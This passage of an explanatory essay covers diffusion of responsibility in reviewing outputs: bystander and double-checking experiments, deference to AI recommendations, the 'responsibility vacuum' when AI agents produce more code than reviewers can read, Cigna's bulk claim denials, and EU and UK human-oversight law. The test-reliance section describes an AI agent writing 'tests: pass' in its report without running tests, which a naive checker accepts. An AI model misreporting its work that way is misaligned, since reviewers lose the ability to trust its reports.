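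| Who the student thought could hear the seizure | Students | Reported it before the voice went silent | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought they were the only witness eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought there were four others. Nobody who hadn't reported it within three minutes ever did.

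Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding what to do. Personality tests, including one of social responsibility, did not predict how fast anyone acted. Students in the larger groups said they knew others were present but that this had made no difference. The results suggest otherwise, so an organisation can't find out whether a shared queue makes its reviewers less careful just by asking them.

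Darley and Latané suggested three reasons why witnesses hold back: they share the pressure to help, they share the blame for doing nothing, and each can assume that somebody else has already gone for help. The last reason can apply even to conscientious people. An engineer who assumes that a colleague has dealt with the hotel alert is making a reasonable guess that happens to be wrong. The engineer would not have to guess if the channel showed whether anyone had taken up the alert.

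The victim was probably no better off with more witnesses, because each was less likely to act. If each of *n* witnesses independently has a probability *P* of helping by a certain time, the probability that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. Using the percentages from the table, the chance that someone had helped by the time the voice went silent was 85% with one witness, 86% with two and 84% with five. Earlier in the seizure, after 45 seconds, the chance was about 50% with one witness and zero with five.

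### What later research changed

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) is a meta-analysis, combining the results of the many experiments that followed. It found that people were generally less likely to help when others were present. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* summarises the meta-analysis as finding a weaker effect when the situation seemed dangerous, when the attacker was present and when helping carried a physical risk. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* states that the effect does not hold in dangerous emergencies and can reverse. The two accounts are compatible if the effect is weaker on average in dangerous situations and reverses in some of them.

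According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, bystanders intervened in just over 90% of real incidents of public aggression recorded by security cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. This doesn't show that each bystander is unaffected by the others. If ten people watch a fight and each independently has only a 21% chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one of them does is also just over 90%.

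An unread alert has none of the features that weaken the bystander effect. The engineers can't see anyone in danger, no attacker is present, and cancelling hotel rooms carries no physical risk. The intercom experiment may be a better guide to a shared inbox than to a street fight. It is less useful for understanding how people check a draft, because the students heard an obvious emergency. A reviewer has to look for an error that may not be there, and can look carefully or carelessly.

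### Diffusion, loafing and deference

Social loafing is psychologists' term for a drop in effort on a shared task. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* traces the idea to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who studied how horses and oxen, and then human labourers, performed in groups.

Loafing is easy to confuse with diffusion of responsibility. If none of the museum's six curators opened the draft label for the bronze because each expected another to do it, that was diffusion of responsibility. If several opened it but only skimmed it because others would read it too, they were loafing.

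Reviewers may also defer to the AI. A curator who is the museum's only reviewer might read a label closely, think the date looks odd and accept it anyway because the AI is usually right about bronzes. Assigning each label to one curator should reduce diffusion and loafing, but it wouldn't help here because this curator already had sole charge of the label.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports that people are most likely to put in less effort when nobody can assess their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a colleague does it well and when their own work duplicates somebody else's. A second check of usually correct output can easily meet all these conditions. But people often do simple, familiar tasks better when others are present, and they may compete if everyone can see who did what.

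### The arithmetic of a second check

A second checker looks like a very good investment on paper. EU law even requires at least two people to verify certain biometric matches.

Suppose a document contains 100 errors and one checker finds 80 of them. If a second checker finds 80% of the remaining 20, only four are left. But if each checker relaxes because of the other and finds only 55% of the errors present, the first leaves 45 and the second finds about 25 of those, which leaves 20. Together they find about 80 errors, no more than one careful checker would find alone.

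The formula for the seizure also applies to checking, with finding an error in place of reporting an emergency. The larger the group, the fewer errors each member has to find for the group to match one good checker. Three checkers will together find 80% of the errors if each finds about 42%, and six will do so if each finds about 24%.

A double check catches more errors if only the second person relaxes. If the first checker still finds 80 of 100 errors and the second finds 55% of the other 20, nine are left. That is far fewer than the 20 one person would miss, but more than twice the four the organisation expected.

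The calculation also assumes that the errors the first checker misses are no harder to find than the rest, but they usually are. If 20 of the 100 errors depend on a fact that neither checker knows, the second checker will find none of those 20, however hard they try. A double check that finds fewer errors than expected is therefore not proof of loafing. Detecting loafing requires comparing how well people check when they share the task with how well they check alone.

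Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, showed with an economic model that adding people to a task can make a system less reliable, because each can save effort by relying on the others. In the example above, two checkers do worse than one careful person when each checker's rate falls below about 55%. At 50% each, the pair finds 75 errors, five fewer than the careful person finds alone.

### Double checks in the laboratory

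Several experiments have tested whether people check less when they share the duty. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people three tasks that imitated work in a chemical plant's control room. One task was to cross-check an automated process that rarely failed. Some participants were solely responsible for this task, while others shared it. Those who shared it checked less, and two of them together made no more checks than one person working alone.

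In two further experiments, Cymek (2018, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*) varied how participants expected to be evaluated. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the team did no better than one person. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and the team found more failures than one person would.

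A 25% drop would not always cancel the benefit of a second person. If people working alone found 80% of failures, each partner would find 60% after the drop, and together they would find 84% if their misses were independent. The real pairs may have lacked this small advantage because both partners missed the same failures, or because people working alone found more than 80%, leaving less room for improvement.

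The feedback result suggests that sharing a duty does not by itself make people careless. Both groups shared the task, but in one group each person expected somebody to look at their results. Bovens would call that somebody a forum. An earlier error-checking experiment, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), found that redundancy can make people more or less accountable depending on the arrangement, and that accountability can make them more accurate and keep them at the task longer.

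In many organisations, the second person starts checking only when the first has finished. Cymek and Manzey studied this in 2022 with a task in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. According to the summary in *Lean back or lean in?*, second checkers who saw that the first made almost no mistakes checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. This is understandable, since most of their checks found nothing. But the second check is meant to catch the few defects the first one misses, so a very good first checker can make the second check less effective.

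An AI system that has been right for weeks could have the same effect on the person who checks its work. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested something close to this by replacing the first checker with a robot. They asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that an industrial robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. In fact, the robot only moved a webcam over some boards, and the researchers had prepared the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the experiment, but five defects in the final quarter were unmarked.

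Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot. Yet both groups spent about the same time on each board, examined close to 90% of its area, and said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that students in the robot group looked at the defects without really taking them in, as pilots in an earlier study had looked at a cockpit display without noticing that the autopilot was in the wrong mode.

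This is a problem for an organisation that judges its reviewers by how long they keep a file open. But the experiment was small and its statistical evidence is fairly weak. It also can't separate loafing from deference. The students may have relaxed because they had a partner, or because the partner had been right about everything for three-quarters of the session. A third group that worked after an equally accurate human could have helped separate the two.

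People do not always loaf when they share a task. In an earlier experiment described in the same paper, people worked alone, with another person or with a robot to fill gift bags with coloured cotton balls. They performed equally well in all three cases, although those working with the robot tended to report putting in less effort. The researchers thought their measures might have been too crude or the sense of teamwork too weak. It may also be easier to skimp on looking for a hairline crack than on filling a bag, because nobody can see how hard a person is looking.

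How two people share a check also affects its accuracy. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together, as expected, since two people who work together are more likely to make the same mistake.

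### Critical scans sent to two doctors

In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about seriously abnormal scans at a VA medical centre in Houston and its satellite clinics. Each alert went to the clinician who had ordered the scan and, as a safeguard, to the patient's regular doctor if that was someone else.

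The researchers recorded whether anybody opened each alert within two weeks and whether anybody acted on the result within four. If a patient's record showed no action, they usually telephoned the clinician. Nobody opened 217 alerts (18.1%), and nobody acted in time on 92 (7.7%). Clinicians failed to act in time on 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 92 results not acted on in time, 26 led to a new diagnosis, including 11 of cancer.

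The safeguard did not seem to work. In the table, the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high. The ratios are adjusted for other differences, such as the type of scan.

| Outcome | One clinician alerted (589 alerts) | Two clinicians alerted (607 alerts) | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened the alert within two weeks | 12.0% | 24.0% | 2.02 |
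| Nobody acted within four weeks | 6.6% | 8.7% | 1.99 |

The result for unopened alerts is more striking than it looks, because an alert counted as opened if either clinician clicked on it. If two clinicians each independently ignored 12% of their alerts, both would ignore the same one only 1.4% of the time. In fact, both ignored the same alert 24% of the time. If they were equally careful and acted independently, each would have to ignore about half of their alerts to produce that rate.

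The evidence on follow-up is weaker. The unadjusted difference of about two percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the doubling of the odds appears only after adjustment. Even then, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.06, almost no effect, to 3.48.

One possible explanation, according to Singh and colleagues, is that each clinician left the result to the other. Seven of the clinicians they telephoned volunteered that somebody else was responsible for following up. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* reviews interviews in which primary care doctors also blamed missed follow-up partly on uncertainty about whose job it was.

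But the study can't establish that the second alert caused the problem, because the system did not choose at random which results went to two people. It alerted two people only when someone other than the patient's regular doctor had ordered the scan. That person might be a trainee who was in the clinic for at most a day every two weeks, or a specialist who barely knew the patient. Such results might be missed more often even if only one person received them. Singh and colleagues adjusted for the type of clinician, but they could not adjust for every difference between regular doctors and the others who ordered scans. They also had no comparison group in which someone other than the regular doctor ordered the scan and only one clinician got the alert.

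Clinicians also sometimes read the scan report directly and acted on it without opening the alert, so some regular doctors may have dealt with results that appear in the data as ignored.

To find out whether the second alert did harm, a hospital would have to choose at random which of these results go to two clinicians. Repeating the study elsewhere would also help, because it covered a single centre with its own software and customs. The findings might differ at a hospital with a clear rule about who follows up.

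Clinicians failed to act in time on 1.5% of results when the radiologist also spoke to one of them, compared with 11.3% when the system only sent an alert and the patient was not admitted to hospital. A conversation makes it hard to believe somebody else is dealing with the problem. However, radiologists probably saved their calls for the most urgent findings, which clinicians would have acted on faster anyway.

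### When the other party is an AI

Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) extend the idea of loafing to people who work with AI. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, they use "algorithmic loafing" for cases where people mindlessly follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to analyse them. They thought a run of correct recommendations could cause this, and tested the idea with 239 people who made decisions in a criminal justice setting under eight conditions.

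The conditions made little difference to overall accuracy, but they mattered when the machine was wrong. Participants who saw only the machine's explanations were better at overriding its mistakes, while those the researchers had induced to loaf did poorly. This seems closer to deference than to loafing in the original sense. The participants had reason to trust the machine, which could have made them less critical even if they felt fully responsible for the decision.

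Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested deference more directly. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed mark of five out of ten. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was eight for some teachers, making the proposed mark too harsh, and two for others, making it too lenient. The researchers attributed the proposed mark at random to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own marks.

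When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, while those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.58 points away. That is a difference of 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the estimated difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

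Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says teachers were less likely to correct the AI's harsh marks, but the experiment measured how far their marks remained from the fair mark. A teacher who raised a five to a seven had corrected the mark, though not enough. Perhaps more surprisingly, teachers left nearly half of the three-point error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. They could have used the checklist to remove it completely.

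It isn't clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as capable and, to a lesser extent, as responsible for its marks. But they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient cases, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

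A third experiment comes closer to testing shared responsibility. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, asked 96 physicians to diagnose ten written cases, first alone and then with advice from ChatGPT. One group was told that they bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group saw reminders of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed, and a control group had none of these arrangements.

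| Group (24 physicians each) | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Reminder at each disagreement | 71.7% |

Physicians who shared responsibility equally seemed to do worse than the control group, although the difference in accuracy could be chance. More clearly, their confidence was a much poorer guide to whether they were right. One would expect this if sharing responsibility made physicians less careful, but Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, so they offer diffusion of responsibility only as a possible explanation. Physicians who bore all the responsibility did not beat the control group, which suggests that responsibility was not all that mattered. Reminding people of their responsibility at the right moment may have worked better than giving them more of it at the start.

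None of these experiments tests what happens when nobody has the job of reviewing. Each teacher had one piece of work to mark and no colleague who might have marked it instead, and the participants in the criminal justice experiment knew that the decisions were theirs to make. The experiments therefore show how well people review an AI's output once they have the task, but not how often anyone would take it on unasked. To measure that, researchers would have to send the same output to several people without assigning it to any of them. Meta has studied a similar situation, in which a code change is sent to a whole team.

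Suppose a school's marking software sends its results to an inbox that all the teachers share, and it gives a pupil five out of ten for work that deserves eight. The teachers in Greece would have raised that mark, though not by enough. At this school, if every teacher assumes that a colleague is checking the inbox, the mark will stay at five.

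## What happens to review when AI produces more than people can read?

The school could put one teacher in charge of the inbox so that nobody assumes a colleague is checking it. But if the software marks 300 pieces of work a day and each careful check takes 15 minutes, that teacher will fall further behind every day or start accepting marks without checking them.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that when AI agents write much of a software team's code, reviewers still have the power to approve a change but no longer have time to understand it. This can happen even if everyone follows the procedure and all the tools work as intended.

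### Authority and capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar say that a person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to initiate it and the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker, whether or not they understand the decision. They limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong, such as releasing software or making a payment.

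A person has capacity for a decision if, in the time available, they can work out what went into it, what it does and how it might go wrong, well enough to deserve responsibility for it. Capacity takes time, attention and access to the code as well as expertise, so even an excellent programmer has very little of it when their review queue is long enough.

Owens and colleagues used "responsibility vacuum" for monitoring work that no profession in a hospital claims. Romanchuk and Bondar give the term a narrower meaning, which applies to a single decision *D*. *E* stands for any person or other entity:

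ResponsibilityVacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

A vacuum exists when a decision is made and no one person had both the authority to make it and the capacity to review it. This can happen even if one person had the authority and another had the capacity. Suppose a junior developer has studied a change all afternoon and knows it is faulty but has no authority to block it, while the manager who approves it has never opened it. There is still a vacuum, even though the manager's name is on the approval.

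### More changes than one person can read

The model compares *G*, the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, with *H*, the number a person can properly verify in that time. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per change, *H* is 32 for an eight-hour day without breaks. If agents submit 300 changes that day, the reviewer can approve them all only by spending an average of 96 seconds or less on each.

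| Changes submitted per day (*G*) | *G* ÷ *H* | Time for each if one person approves them all | Reviewers needed to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 15 minutes | 1 |
| 80 | 2.5 | 6 minutes | 3 |
| 300 | 9.4 | 96 seconds | 10 |
| 1,000 | 31.3 | 29 seconds | 32 |

As long as *G* is no higher than *H*, one person can have both authority and capacity. When *G* is higher than *H*, Romanchuk and Bondar expect review to get worse, and above some higher threshold they expect it to stop affecting decisions at all. They write this second condition as *G* > *τH*, where *τ* depends on how complex the decisions are, how expert the reviewer is and what tools they have. If the reviewer in the example needed at least six minutes to make sense of a change, *τ* would be 2.5 and the threshold would be 80 changes a day.

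Once AI produces more changes than a reviewer can read, the reviewer approves them without reviewing them, relying on some other sign that they are fine, such as a message that the tests passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review". The system records the same approval as it would for a change that somebody had read closely.

### How far the model can be trusted

Romanchuk and Bondar have no data on real reviewers, and their examples are schematic. They say they don't need to measure *τ* to make their argument, because for any fixed *H* some value of *G* will be too high. That is true, but it doesn't show that any particular team has reached that value.

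*H* doesn't have to stay fixed either. Ten reviewers can verify 320 changes a day, which is enough for the 300. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that capacity can grow with staff, but they assume that organisations prefer speed to careful checking and that agents can multiply faster than reviewers. Many companies may behave like this, but they don't have to. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the share of merged agent-written changes that had no human review fell sharply between mid-2025 and early 2026. Some of the newer reviews may have been formalities, but the trend is a reason not to treat the vacuum as inevitable.

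The sharp threshold is also an assumption. Romanchuk and Bondar call it a "phase transition", like water freezing, but a reviewer's understanding might decline gradually as the time per change shrinks. Which is true affects how a reviewer should spend the day. Suppose 30 of the 300 changes contain an error, and a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a change finds 80% of the errors. A reviewer who reads 32 changes properly and ignores the rest would find two or three errors on average. If the reviewer can still find 20% of the errors at 96 seconds per change, they would find six by skimming all 300. If 96 seconds is too short to understand anything, they would find none by skimming, and would do better to read 32 and leave the others waiting.

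The definition is also hard to apply to one decision at a time. The reviewer could give any one of the 300 changes a full 15 minutes, so it seems odd to say that they lacked the capacity to review that change, even though they lacked the capacity to review all 300. Romanchuk and Bondar deal with this by counting only the time available for each decision, but that time depends on how many changes the reviewer's manager expects by the evening.

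### Whether more automated tests help

Romanchuk and Bondar agree that automated tests catch errors. But they argue that when a reviewer is overloaded, adding more tests after faulty code gets through can widen the gap between approving a change and understanding it.

Each new test gives the reviewer another result to look at in the same amount of time. Reading "all tests passed" takes a second and reading the code takes 15 minutes, so a reviewer under pressure will rely more on the results. Eventually the whole team may rarely open the code, which makes it harder to understand when they do. If a reviewer who is out of practice needs 20 minutes per change, *H* falls from 32 to 24, and the 300 changes need 13 reviewers instead of ten.

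The test result may also be unreliable. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a checking program that only searches an agent's report for the words "tests: pass", so it accepts the report even if the agent wrote those words without running any tests. After a failure, the reviewer can truthfully say that the check passed, and investigators may never find anyone who both approved the change and understood it.

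This account fits what some developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues in interviews about relying on tests. But Romanchuk and Bondar did not measure whether reviewers read less code when they have more test results. A company could find out by showing extra results to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted mistakes each half catches.

The product may improve even if reviewers read less. In the example, ten reviewers who read everything without any tests would miss six of the 30 errors. Tests that catch 90% of errors would miss three, even if nobody read the changes. Tests might also save reviewers time by dealing with routine problems. If that cut the reading time from 15 minutes to five per change, one person could verify 96 changes a day. Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that better tools can raise the threshold, but say that enough extra volume will always exceed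 it.

A team can therefore have fewer errors but more changes that nobody understands. Whether the team is better off depends on which errors its tests miss, and one of those could be as disruptive as the ferry company's timetable error.

Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that an organisation has to limit the number of changes, make somebody responsible for whole batches, or openly let the software decide.

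### Bulk denials at Cigna

Reviewers were approving decisions without reading them long before AI agents wrote code. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers.

Cigna had a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. If a claim didn't match the list, the system sent it for denial to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employed to review claims. Former employees said that the directors did not see patients' records and signed the denials in batches. One former employee, a doctor, said that signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

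According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, the work would have taken 10,000 hours, which is more than 30 doctors working full-time for the two months. One director denied 121,000 claims. Even if that doctor had done nothing else during working hours, they would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

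On this account, the directors had authority over every denial but lacked the capacity to review most of them. But Cigna's volume had a different cause from the volume in Romanchuk and Bondar's model, where agents produce more than reviewers can read. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and a doctor both looked at the claim, so paying small claims was often cheaper. PxDx greatly reduced the cost of denying them. In 2014, for instance, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. It estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

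If Cigna's doctors had needed to read each file, the company might well have gone back to paying many of these claims instead of hiring dozens more doctors. The effect of too little review depends partly on what happens to unread cases. Cigna's patients got a bill, but the company could have paid the claims instead.

It is also hard to find a responsibility vacuum around the decision to set up PxDx, because the people involved had time to consider how the system would work. A former official who helped to conceive it said that colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that Cigna's lawyers said it was acceptable. A manager who gives one reviewer 300 changes a day also has time to work out that this leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

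Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed after he received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had just found one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who had read his medical record decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

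One case can't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A congressional committee that asked Cigna for documents pointed to a different group of patients, those in the company's Medicare Advantage plans. ProPublica reported that these patients appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. The error rate for PxDx denials could be much lower than 80%, because PxDx dealt with cheaper procedures after treatment and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

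### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer public reply, Cigna says it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through the system. It says nobody lost treatment, because the check came afterwards, and that doctors who had entered the wrong code could resubmit the claim. It also says that patients who used in-network providers should not have received a bill, and that PxDx matched codes without using algorithms or artificial intelligence.

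If the 94% payment rate applied in those two months of 2022, PxDx handled about five million claims and paid 4.7 million of them without a doctor's review. Few patients would object to those automatic payments. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* adds that Medicare and many insurers have similar rules about which diagnoses justify a test, and that ProPublica did not report which diagnoses were on van Terheyden's claim.

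These are good arguments for automatic matching, since a computer can tell whether two codes match and a doctor who compares them again adds little. But Cigna refused these claims as not medically necessary, which is a judgement about a patient, and sent letters with a doctor's signature. If the codes were enough to decide a claim, the signature made the review sound more thorough than it was. Otherwise, the decision needed a doctor's judgement, and 1.2 seconds was not enough time for that.

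### The lawsuit

Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. Their plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading. Judge Dale Drozd wrote that a plan with this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that, on the facts alleged, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

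At that stage the judge had to assume that the policyholders' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

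Cigna also won part of the ruling. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the policyholders had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six had no standing to challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna had provided evidence that the system never handled their claims and they had none to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients in such cases can seldom prove how an insurer processed a claim.

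By August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The policyholders planned to ask in October for permission to represent a wider class, and the trial was scheduled for November 2027 under the existing timetable. A similar case was under way in Connecticut.

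### California's law on physician review

California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the policyholders relied on that rule. In 2024 the state added rules about software through SB 1120, a bill sponsored by the California Medical Association. The association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with* (2024) describes the bill and refers to recent news reports about health plans' use of such software. The governor signed the bill that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

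AGORA's text of *California SB 1120* (2024) bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Because the ban includes any "other software tool", it matters less whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. The law also covers reviews done after treatment, as Cigna's were. The professional who decides must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. A medical director who saw nothing about the patient except a pair of codes would find it hard to comply.

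The law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many denials one doctor may sign. It sets only maximum times for decisions, such as five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. An insurer could display the patient's history on the screen and still expect a decision in 30 seconds. The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial, but that professional may have signed thousands of denials that month and remember nothing about the patient.

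## Who must answer when an unreviewed output does harm?

California's law lets a doctor telephone the professional responsible for a denial, but few of the outputs described so far named anyone to contact. If a law gives someone the duty to review an output, leaving it unread is itself a breach. Otherwise, a court has to decide after the harm who should have taken more care.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

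The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, divides the duty between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The duty applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants.

The provider has to make oversight possible. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, it must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

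- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving unexpectedly
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system safely

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Once that duty applies, an employer that uses software to rank applicants can't say that overseeing it was nobody's job.

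But oversight is looser than review, because neither rule requires a person to look at every output before it takes effect. Suppose a retailer's software ranks 2,000 applications a week, and the retailer assigns a trained personnel officer who can overrule any ranking. At ten minutes per application, the officer can read 210 in a 35-hour week, and nobody reads the other 1,790. A regulator might decide that the officer lacked the necessary support, but the Act sets no limit on outputs per overseer and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

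There may also be little evidence that anyone holds the role. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but the personnel officer could appear on it without knowing that the software exists.

Article 14(5) is much stricter, but covers only remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Requiring separate checks is sensible, given the experiments in which pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Under the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for different organisations, and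 one of them may be the system's operator.

EU or national lawmakers can lift the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest, so some of the people with the most to lose from a mistake may have only one reviewer, or none.

### When the duties apply, and to what

Neither duty applies yet. Most high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, explaining that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as certain medical devices.

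Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count as high-risk. The school's marking software would probably qualify, but a newspaper supplement, a museum label or a ferry timetable would not. Content moderation isn't listed either, and has its own rules in the Digital Services Act.

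The Act also exempts systems in the listed areas that were already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. An employer that installs ranking software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without any duty under the Act to assign someone to oversee it.

The amendments also narrowed the rules on products. A component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component. Industrial machinery moves to a separate regulation, and the Commission must write AI requirements for machinery that apply by August 2028. Those requirements must reflect Article 14, so manufacturers will still have to make oversight possible. But the list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26, which would have required a factory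 to assign someone to carry out that oversight.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is classified as high-risk. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, a provider can't exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties.

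Breaking either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fine goes to the authorities, so an applicant whom the retailer's software wrongly rejected would need another law to get compensation.

### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many decisions outside the AI Act's high-risk list. It restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve" and claiming that the decision was not solely automated.

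Regulators anticipated this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, an organisation can't avoid the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions by having staff rubber-stamp the software's output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

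The UK has since written this idea into its own version of the law. Under rules in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that for their involvement to count, a person should assess the decision before it applies to anyone, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. They should do this for every decision, because a spot check leaves the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement in its decisions.

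The clerk who approves 400 refusal letters a day would fail this test in several ways, so the law would probably still treat all 400 as automated decisions.

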